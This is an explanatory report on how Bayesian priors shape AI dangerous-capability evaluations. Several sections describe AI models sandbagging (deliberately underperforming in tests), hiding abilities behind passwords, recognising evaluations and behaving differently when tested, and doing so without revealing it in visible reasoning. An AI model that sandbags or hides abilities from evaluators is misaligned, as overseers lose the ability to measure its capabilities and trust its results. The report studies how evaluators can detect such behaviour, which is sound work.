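The analysis also needed priors for the numerical parameters, such as how widely task difficulties vary. Two AI coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, chose all of these priors, which the analyst thought "appear reasonable enough". Models from the same two companies were among those being evaluated. This probably did little harm, since the data contain thousands of runs and the code is public. But the priors would matter most where the data are least informative, including on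 how the growth rate will change in future, and a general impression that they look reasonable is weak justification for relying on them there.

The definition of an 80% time horizon mattered more. Under one definition, it is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. Another definition uses a random task of that length, which could be unusually hard. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gave 21 minutes and the second 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes.

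The second definition is more useful for predicting success on a new task, but analysts who use it can still get very different answers. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model using that definition, and found 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the gap came from tasks whose human completion times are guesses. If an analyst treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, tasks of the same length appear to vary more, and the 80% horizon gets shorter.

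### Two readings of one trial with novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, with 153 participants, of whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory biology. On the primary outcome, 4 of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). But in a Bayesian analysis added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

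Most of the contrast comes from the choice of outcome. Only nine people reached the primary endpoint, so it provides very little information. With a uniform prior on each group's success rate, there is a 36% probability that access to AI models raised the rate, and the ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 2.7. The estimate of 1.4 is for success on individual tasks, so it uses results that the primary endpoint leaves out. The two results are compatible, because a modest advantage on each task could easily fail to show up among nine successes.

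The prior still matters for the estimate of 1.4. If the uncertainty about the logarithm of the ratio is roughly Gaussian, the published interval implies about an 85% probability that AI models helped at all and a 13% probability that they at least doubled the chance of success. Suppose two analysts treat the published interval as the evidence and combine it with their own priors. One is a sceptic who expects no effect and is 95% sure that the ratio lies between one half and 2. The other is worried, expects a doubling and is 95% sure that the ratio lies between 1 and 4.

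| Analyst | Probability of at least a doubling, before the trial | After the trial | Estimated ratio after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.2 |
| Worried | 50% | 20% | 1.6 |

The published interval already reflects whatever Hong and colleagues assumed, so these figures show how sensitive the conclusion is to the prior and do not correct it. Both analysts now think a doubling is less likely, and the worried one has changed position considerably. They still differ by a factor of more than ten on the question a biosecurity official would probably care about most. If the official acted whenever the probability of a doubling exceeded 10%, the two analysts would recommend opposite decisions.

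No prior can correct for the fact that the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. A reader cannot be sure that they would have reported it if it had shown a ratio of 0.9, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the same number from an analysis fixed in advance. It may still be right, and the results on individual tasks are worth using because the trial had so few successes on its main outcome.

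### What developers leave to judgement

Developers usually explain in words how they decided whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The committee that makes OpenAI's "holistic judgment" can use earlier beliefs without writing down a prior, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the conclusion came from the tests.

Developers sometimes say that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets them add safeguards before they are certain, which is sensible when missing a capability could lead to serious harm. But the phrase covers a wide range of probabilities. After the ten failed attacks discussed earlier, the probability that the success rate was at least 1% was 89.5% for the analyst with the uniform prior and 33.4% for the analyst with the sceptical prior. Both could truthfully say that they cannot rule it out, and so could someone who put the probability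 at 2%. To turn the phrase into a rule, a developer would have to state how low the probability must be for a capability to count as ruled out, and which prior to use in calculating it.

Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 shows how a judgement can affect the interpretation of a test. The company sampled 1,000 transcripts to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming in dangerous-capability evaluations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would hide its abilities without ever mentioning this in its visible reasoning. The stronger that belief, the more reassuring it is to find no sign of deliberate underperformance in the transcripts, but the transcripts themselves cannot confirm the belief. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under Anthropic's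 existing level of safeguards, but argued that the process behind such decisions was breaking down.

A developer that brings in an outside evaluator may still have to judge for itself whether the evidence crosses a threshold. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's own AI research, using five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publishing it in the system card. According to the summary, METR did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic still had to make that judgement.

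Six weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time METR had access to internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Two careful people with different priors can reach different conclusions from such evidence, and outside readers cannot check how much it should have changed either person's view.

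Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

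Mowshowitz had expected a result like this and changed his mind only slightly. He argued that anyone who made a large update must have estimated wrongly before. That is too strong, because someone with little information should hold a wide prior, which good evidence should move a lot. The criticism is fairer when applied to someone who had been confident of a small speed-up. A prior tightly concentrated around 1.2 would barely move when combined by Bayes' theorem with an interval as wide as 1.3 to 3. Anyone who held such a prior and now believes in a doubling has in effect abandoned it, and should explain why.

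## What does a failed test prove if it may have missed the capability?

The calculations with ten failed attacks assumed that poor elicitation never causes a failure. Without that assumption, an analyst must also estimate the detection probability d, the probability that an evaluation shows a capability if the system has it. After a null result, either the system lacks the capability or the evaluators missed it. The probability of each explanation depends on the prior for the capability and the prior for d.

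### The second prior

Write π for the prior probability that the system has the capability. Suppose there are no false alarms, so a system without the capability always produces a null result. A system with the capability produces one with probability 1 − d. Bayes' theorem then gives

probability of the capability after a null result = π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

In terms of odds, a null result multiplies the prior odds by 1 − d.

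| Detection probability | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 41.2% | 86.3% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 28.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

If a test has a 60% chance of detecting a capability that is present, an analyst who started with a 90% prior will still think the capability is probably there after the model fails. A failure lowers a 50% prior below 5% only if the detection probability is at least about 95%, and a 90% prior only if it is above 99%.

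Evaluators rarely know d, so they need a distribution for it. For a single null result, only the average of that distribution matters, as long as d is unrelated to whether the system has the capability. Suppose one analyst is sure that d is 0.6, while another thinks it is either 0.2 or 1, with equal probability. Both lower their probability that the system has the capability from 50% to 28.6%. If a repeat of the test also gives a null result, the first analyst goes down to 13.8%, but the second only to 24.2%. The first null result had already made 0.2 the more likely value of d for the second analyst, and repeating an insensitive test adds little evidence.

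### Why repeating the test may not help

Suppose the evaluators use the same prompts and tools in every run, and these are adequate with probability one half. If they are adequate, a capable system succeeds in half its runs. If they are not, it never succeeds. The probability that a capable system fails ten times is then

1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2)^10 = 0.5005

Ten failures lower the probability that the model has the capability from a prior of 50% to 33.4%. Repeating the test can never lower it below one third, because inadequate elicitation would explain a thousand failures as well as it explains ten.

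| Failures in a row | Shared elicitation | Independent runs, 25% success rate | Independent runs, 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 29.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 33.4% | 5.3% | 0.1% |

After ten failures, an analyst who treated the runs as independent, with a 50% success rate for a capable system, would report a 0.1% chance that the system has the capability. Part of this error comes from ignoring inadequate elicitation altogether. A more careful analyst might notice that a capable system succeeds in only a quarter of runs on average, and use that rate instead. This analyst would still report only 5.3%, because they would still be treating the runs as independent.

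In this example, the failures also lower the probability that the elicitation was adequate from 50% to 33.4%. If the system does have the capability, the prompts and tools were almost certainly inadequate.

Evaluators would learn more by changing the set-up than by repeating it. If they split the ten runs between two set-ups, each with an independent 50% chance of being adequate, ten failures would lower the estimated probability of the capability to 21.0%. With ten such set-ups, one for each run, it would fall to 5.3%. Both figures are optimistic because a single team is likely to make the same mistake in several set-ups.

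### What lowers the detection probability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper bound. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common type of memory error) in an early test. When Project Naptime improved the scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around the model, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. An evaluator who had defined the dangerous capability as exploiting half of these flaws would have wrongly concluded from the first test that the model lacked it.

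Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that a null result is not strong evidence that a capability is absent. By the formula above, that is true when d is low or unknown and false when d is close to 1. They nearly accept this for misuse, where evaluators only need to get more out of a system than an attacker could and may have advantages such as access to fine-tuning. Here d is the probability that evaluators find a capability that an attacker could use, which may be high if the attacker is an amateur and much lower if it is a state. They are more pessimistic about autonomous systems, which might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out.

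Refusals can also hide a capability, because a model trained to decline harmful requests may fail a test it could otherwise pass. Evaluators can get around this by testing a version without the safety training. Barnett and Thiergart count this as one of the evaluators' advantages, although the advantage disappears if someone steals the model.

If a task is broken because a file is missing or the scoring program rejects correct answers, every system fails and d for that task is zero. Evaluators can catch many such faults by running a known correct solution through the same environment and scorer before they test the model.

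Another possible cause is deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. Suppose d would otherwise be 90%, but a capable system has a 10% chance of underperforming throughout the evaluation. Then d falls to 81%, and a null result lowers a 50% prior to 16.0% instead of 9.1%. More runs would not help, because the underperformance affects all of them.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the AI policy institute IAPS, describes growing evidence that sandbagging already happens. But to estimate d, an analyst needs to know how often a capable system sandbags, and individual examples don't show this. Analysts also can't count on models to reveal sandbagging in their visible reasoning. Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to do so, but Mowshowitz objected that this might stop being true just when hidden abilities became most dangerous.

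### How often models recognise a test

We have better evidence on whether models can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. It measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

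The scores depend partly on the method. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes did little better than chance for another, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model. They also found that 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts was due to which model produced them. Comparisons that ignored this could rank the models in the wrong order.

Models also recognise tests more easily when asked than when unprompted. Li and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports that Anthropic saw more such remarks from that model than from other recent ones, though one of Anthropic's measures showed the opposite. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one frontier model made such remarks so often that an outside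 evaluator declined to give an assessment of its alignment.

Counting remarks probably understates awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple classifier could use the internal activations of each of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a difference inside the model need not affect its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Awareness lowers d only when it leads a capable system to fail. In several experiments that Li and colleagues cite, altering the internal signals associated with test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. These results make the concern credible, but they do not show how often a model hides a dangerous ability.

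If more capable models are better at noticing tests, d may fall as capabilities rise. The formula still works, because it only uses the value of d for systems that have the capability. But a value measured on older, weaker models could be too high for the model the evaluators want to assess.

### What weak tests do over time

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when evaluators test a series of increasingly dangerous systems. They place all dangers on a single scale, assume no false alarms, and estimate a system's danger by the highest level that any test detects. A function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at danger level u. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

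exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, and a system has passed a threshold by a distance Δ, the detection probability is therefore

d = 1 − e^(−kΔ)

A system only just past the threshold is easy to miss, and d rises as the system goes further beyond it.

Their illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one level per time step. They compare a high sensitivity with one a quarter as large, first with testing across the whole scale and then with testing that nearly stops above level 6.

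| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | Close to zero | 0.5 steps |
| Low throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| High, very low above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Low, very low above level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second, even though the testing is worse, because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects. Crossings that would have been detected late are the most likely to be missed entirely. A record of short delays is therefore weak evidence of good testing unless the evaluators also know how many crossings they missed.

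The model's estimates are also biased downward, because without false alarms the estimated danger can never exceed the true level. With constant sensitivity, the average shortfall settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for the high-sensitivity tests and two levels for the others. The shortfall grows quickly where testing nearly stops. If the threshold lies in that region, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% even with the high-sensitivity tests.

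Bova and colleagues also simulate competition between developers that reduces spending on new tests. The early tests track danger well until capabilities exceed what they can detect, and then the underestimate of danger grows suddenly. The researchers recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Without the first kind, nobody sees danger rising towards the threshold, and without the second, the underestimate grows over time.

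Bova and colleagues say these numbers are illustrations. They looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, another evaluation group, but could not work out what sensitivities the results implied. They also assume that failing the harder tests does not change the chance of passing an easier one, but inadequate elicitation would affect both. A one-half chance of a fault that disables every test would raise the chance of never detecting the crossing in the second row from just under 10% to about 54%. The model is more useful for seeing how gaps in testing cause delays than for estimating d.

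### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Even with good elicitation, a test can miss a dangerous behaviour that is very rare. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, so d is about 1%. Ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred of them.

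Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information out of such an evaluation. A failed attempt gives one yes-or-no result, but a prompt that usually fails may still have a small probability of success. They call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They measure it either from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer or by sampling many answers. They then convert it to a score,

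ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. For each one they estimate S, the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

Extending the line to S = 1/n gives a rough forecast of the score of the riskiest of n deployment prompts. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts can therefore provide a forecast for 100,000, even if none of the 1,000 produced the behaviour.

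Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models, using requests for harmful chemical and biological information. When they predicted the probability that the riskiest prompt would produce a specific harmful answer, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They reported a share of 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The researchers' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

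But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers and checked them for useful information, the method's average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt. Deployment was also at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Each line was fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the evaluation.

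Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The researchers suggest that the true curve may bend upwards beyond the observed scores, or that deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. In the second case, no method that uses only the common prompts can make a reliable forecast. They propose fine-tuning models to make their worst failures more predictable. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

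Evaluators can also use importance sampling, which makes rare failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by creating less safe versions of a model. The method estimates how often a given prompt leads to a harmful answer, but someone still has to think of the prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

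These methods help when tests miss a behaviour because it rarely occurs. They help much less if every test run lacked a necessary tool, since even the highest scores would then come from the same inadequate set-up.

### How an evaluator could estimate d

To estimate a detection probability directly, evaluators need systems that they know have the capability. They can train a model to hide an ability it already has, then ask a second team to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, which involved researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two.

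The second team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activations, but it classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly classified all three normal ones as underperforming. In a second round, the team could also fine-tune the models. It found that training the missed model on a single correct demonstration of a task restored its abilities. The team ran out of time to try this on tasks that required tools, and it wrongly classified the other underperforming model as normal. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the method would have worked on that model too.

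The demonstration had to come from the task being tested. Training on other tasks recovered much of the ability of the model that underperformed on many tasks, but did not help the model that underperformed on only one. This is a problem for evaluators who want to estimate d by fine-tuning on similar tasks.

A gain after fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it. Fine-tuning raised one normal model's score on a science test by ten percentage points. It raised the score of the model that underperformed on a single task by about 35 points on that task, although the password raised it by only 13. Mistaking a taught ability for an existing one is usually a cautious error in a safety decision, but it would distort an estimate of how much ability the original test missed.

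Each successful recovery is evidence that d is high for that elicitation method. With a uniform prior, two recoveries out of two give d an average of 75% and a 5% probability of being below 37%. A null result with the same method would then lower the probability that a model has the capability from 50% to 20%. Evaluators would need 58 recoveries out of 58 to reach a 95% probability that d is above 95%. Taylor and colleagues do not claim a detection rate, because they had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of investigators. They also warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than abilities a model hides on its own.

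Even a long record of recoveries would cover only capabilities that somebody can demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators cannot train a model on examples they do not have, such as a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Evaluators would still have to estimate d by judgement for those capabilities.

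## Can earlier models or expert forecasts supply the prior?

Before they test a model, evaluators can draw a prior from the results of earlier models and similar tasks, or from the judgement of people who know the field.

### Fitting a prior to earlier results

Empirical Bayes means estimating the prior from related data. If success rates in some group follow a Beta distribution with mean m and concentration c, their variance v is m(1 − m)/(c + 1). An analyst who knows the mean and variance of the rates can therefore solve for the concentration:

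c = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose six earlier models completed a simulated attack in 0%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 30% of a large number of runs. The mean is 10% and the variance is 0.013. A beta prior with that mean and variance has a concentration of 5.9, so all the earlier results together are worth about six trials of the new model, even if each old model had a thousand runs. More runs would measure the old models' success rates more precisely, but those rates vary too much to predict the next model's rate well.

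The fitted prior also depends on which models the analyst counts as related. Leaving out the best of the six lowers the prior's mean to 6% and raises its concentration to 12.3. If the new model then succeeds in five runs out of ten, its estimated success rate is 35% with all six models and 26% with five. The analyst may have a good reason to leave a model out, such as that it had better tools than the others, but should give that reason before seeing the new results.

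If every earlier model failed every run, the best-fitting prior puts all its probability on a success rate of zero, and ten more failures would seem to confirm it. Ergun and colleagues avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each earlier record, which is the same as updating a Jeffreys prior with that record. An analyst who fits a prior to data with no successes therefore still needs a conventional default.

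### Letting tasks share information

A hierarchical model estimates individual success rates together with the distribution they come from. AISI's published software for this, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), is designed for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. The paper's data have several levels, with repeated runs of each task, tasks within a subject area, and subject areas within an evaluation. A low score on one reasoning test lowers the estimate for another reasoning test, which statisticians call partial pooling.

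HiBayES works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and assumes that the groups' true values follow a bell curve around a common mean. For each group, the estimate is roughly a weighted average of its own results and that mean:

weight on the group's own results = σ²/(σ² + s²)

Here σ is the spread of the true values between groups, and s² is the sampling variance of the group's own result, which shrinks as the group gets more trials. If σ is zero, every group gets the same estimate, as when METR fitted one slope to all models. If σ is very large, each group's estimate depends almost entirely on its own result.

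With few results, the data cannot determine σ, so its prior matters a great deal. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet does at coding and at reasoning. They use what they call mildly informative priors, and the one for σ puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. Near a success rate of 50%, a spread of 0.2 is about five percentage points, so they are assuming that the model is almost equally good at both. It scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, but the prior did not distort the estimates because they had 1,257 coding results and 6,768 reasoning results.

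The estimates would have been very different with ten results in each area. If a model passed five of ten coding tasks and eight of ten reasoning tasks, the same priors would put both estimates a little above 60%, less than one percentage point apart. Pulling estimates together like this could be a serious mistake for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators need to notice a model that is poor at most cyberattacks but very good at one, and a tight prior on σ would pull the estimate for that attack down towards the others.

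Luettgau and colleagues reject the uniform prior for most evaluations, because the people who run them usually know roughly how hard the tasks are and how models from the same developer have done. They argue that it is better to write this knowledge down where others can criticise it. They also recommend keeping the prior loose enough for data to overturn. As the example shows, whether a prior is loose enough depends on the number of trials.

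There is good evidence that ignoring the levels is worse. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a shorter account for general readers, describes a comparison of two models in which a standard significance test showed differences but the hierarchical analysis showed no meaningful ones. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares HiBayES with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. HiBayES's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times more stable than the bootstrap's when the amount of data changed.

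Repeated runs of the same task are another reason to model the levels. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results on a mathematics benchmark and a tool-use benchmark varied more than independent trials with a fixed success rate would. If the success rates of different tasks follow a Beta distribution with a concentration of 2, ten runs of one task give as much information about the average success rate as 2.5 runs of separate tasks, so counting them as ten would overstate the evidence by a factor of four.

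### What fitted priors gained in practice

Ergun and colleagues tested whether a fitted prior mean improves predictions. They collected 17.7 million public responses and calculated average success rates for 301 AI models, giving each benchmark equal weight. They used each model's average as the prior mean for its results on a new benchmark. If they had too little data on a model, they used the average for all models, about 51%.

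This method was tested on 79 pairs of a system and a benchmark, with the benchmark's own family left out of the data each time. Up to 31 outcomes were revealed, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities was measured at six points along the way. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25.

| Prior mean | Concentration | Average error | Error after 31 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to earlier results | 0.5 | 0.2082 | 0.1744 |
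| Fitted to earlier results | 2 | 0.2003 | 0.1742 |
| Fitted to earlier results | 8 | 0.2094 | 0.1759 |
| Fitted to earlier results | 32 | 0.2288 | 0.1919 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.1742 |
| 0.1 for every pair | 2 | 0.2420 | 0.1751 |

Fitting the prior means to millions of responses did not help. Using a prior mean of 0.5 for every pair did very slightly better, and before any outcomes were known, the fitted means had an error of 0.2531, worse than always predicting 50%. Giving the fitted means more weight made the predictions even worse. With a mean near 50%, a concentration of 32 implies that a model's success rate on a new benchmark will probably be between 33% and 67%, which is far too narrow a range given how much benchmarks differ in difficulty.

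This is weaker evidence against fitted priors than it looks. For 46 of the 79 pairs, the model had no separate average, so the fitted mean was close to 0.5 anyway. Ergun and colleagues had also tuned their method, including its concentration of 2, on the same 79 pairs. The experiment also used ordinary benchmarks. Similar models' results on the same simulated attack should be more informative than one model's average over unrelated tests, but the experiment did not try using them.

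Analysts can also fit the prior to the model they are testing, by using its results on many tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, did this to predict what happens over many attempts. Calculating directly from each task's observed success rate goes wrong when there are few trials. A model with a true success rate of 5% on a task has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row, which would put its estimated chance of ever succeeding at zero. Yet in 60 attempts it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

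Tironi and colleagues instead fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the results on all the tasks. Their data covered 104 model-benchmark combinations, with 80 recorded trials of every task. They used each method to predict two quantities from five of those trials. The first was the chance that 60 attempts all succeed. The second was the chance of at least one success, averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. The table shows the average error for each, in percentage points.

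| Tasks | Observed rates only | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|
| First mathematics collection (30 tasks) | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Second mathematics collection (30–53 tasks) | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| Graduate-level science (3,600 questions) | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The mixture's gain came from predicting results for more attempts than there were trials. When there were no more attempts than trials, the observed rates did better than the mixture on both mathematics collections, and a standard unbiased formula did better everywhere. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend direct estimates whenever there are enough trials to make them.

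The science questions benefited most, probably because the prior was estimated from 3,600 tasks, though they differed in other ways too. With 30 tasks and five trials of each, the 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 percentage points wide. AISI's two simulated networks are far too few tasks to fit a distribution to. If the model fails every trial of every task, this method also estimates the success rate as zero.

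### When the next model is much better

An analyst who bases a prior on earlier models assumes that the new one resembles them. AISI's results on its simulated corporate network show how much this assumption can matter, even between two versions of one model. The older version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Starting from a uniform prior, an analyst who counted the older version's attempts in full would estimate the newer version's success rate at 45%. Counting them at half weight gives 50%, and leaving them out gives 58%.

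Hariri and colleagues allow analysts to reuse earlier evidence "when justified", but it is hard to know in advance when reuse is justified. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that are all solvable by humans, are a severe test of reusing earlier results. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model when the benchmark launched in March 2026, at 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

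This example treats the scores as success rates for simplicity. If an analyst had used a prior for Opus 5 with a mean of 0.5% and a concentration of 100, the prior probability of a success rate of 30% or more would have been less than one in a trillion. Three successes in ten trials would then have raised the estimate to only 3.2%, compared with 25% if the concentration had been 2. The same calculation for Astra, with Opus 5 as the earlier model and six successes in ten trials, gives 33% with a concentration of 100 and 55% with a concentration of 2.

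Both errors underestimate the danger. New models are usually more capable, so assuming no change in the prior will usually make the new model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic released other models between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, and an evaluator might have had some warning from their scores. But an evaluator who had only the March results, with every leading model below 1%, would have had no upward trend to extend.

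Changes in elicitation can also make new results differ from earlier ones. Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with different software that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A prior based on results from one set-up could have been wrong by about 37 percentage points for the other, even though the model was the same.

Mixing two priors can protect against such jumps. The analyst might give 90% weight to the prior based on Opus 4.6, which has a concentration of 100, and 10% to a uniform prior in case the new model is very different. Bayes' theorem then updates the weights according to how well each prior predicted the results. After three successes in ten, the uniform prior's weight rises from 10% to 98%, and the estimate is 33%. After ten failures, its weight falls to 1%, and the estimate is 0.5%. The analyst therefore keeps most of the benefit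 of the earlier results if the new model resembles the old one, and those results have little effect on the estimate if it doesn't.

The analyst still has to choose the probability that the new model breaks from the pattern (10% here), and a few past generations of models are too little data to estimate it with any precision. Expert judgement might help with that choice, which matters most after a null result.

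### Turning judgement into a distribution

Asking an expert "how likely is it that this model is dangerous?" produces a number that nobody can check and that the next expert may interpret differently. Structured elicitation is meant to prevent this. Procedures vary, but most follow steps like these:

1. The organisers define a quantity that someone could in principle measure, such as the share of 1,000 attempts in which a named model, with stated tools and a stated budget, would complete a given attack.
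2. They recruit experts with different backgrounds and give all of them the same evidence.
3. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, usually the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, and explains the reasons.
4. The experts see each other's answers and reasons, often without names, and revise their own. In the Delphi method this happens over several rounds.
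5. The organisers fit a distribution to the answers and combine them.

If an expert's middle estimate of the success rate is 2% and their high estimate is 8.4%, a Beta(1, 34) prior matches both almost exactly. This prior gives a 29% probability that the success rate is below 1%, and that probability rises to 36% after ten failures. Before the test, the expert can check whether both probabilities seem right.

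Combining the experts' views is harder than it sounds. Suppose the organisers give equal weight to the two analysts from earlier, one with the uniform prior and the other with the sceptical Beta(1, 99). After ten failures, the probability that the success rate is below 1% depends on what the organisers average.

| Method of combining the two analysts | Probability that p < 1% after 10 failures |
|---|---|
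| Each updates separately, then average the two probabilities | 38.5% |
| Average the parameters to get Beta(1, 50), then update | 45.3% |
| Mix the two priors half and half, then update | 61.5% |

The last figure is higher because the sceptical prior gave ten failures a 91% probability and the uniform prior gave them only 9%, so updating the mixture shifts most of the weight to the sceptical prior. It is reasonable to give more weight to the prior that predicted the results better, but an organiser who chose the method after the test could pick whichever one gave the conclusion they wanted.

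The width of the prior should also depend on how much experts disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in experts' AI forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. By that measure, a typical expert's distribution has about half the variance of the whole panel's.

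### Weighting experts by their record

Equal weights treat a careful forecaster and a careless one alike. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, in which the organisers also ask questions whose answers they know and the experts do not. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low estimate, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above the high estimate. Writing these expected shares as p₁ to p₄ and the shares that actually occurred as s₁ to s₄, the mismatch is

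D = Σ sᵢ log(sᵢ/pᵢ)

For N questions, Cooke compares 2ND with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the expert's calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

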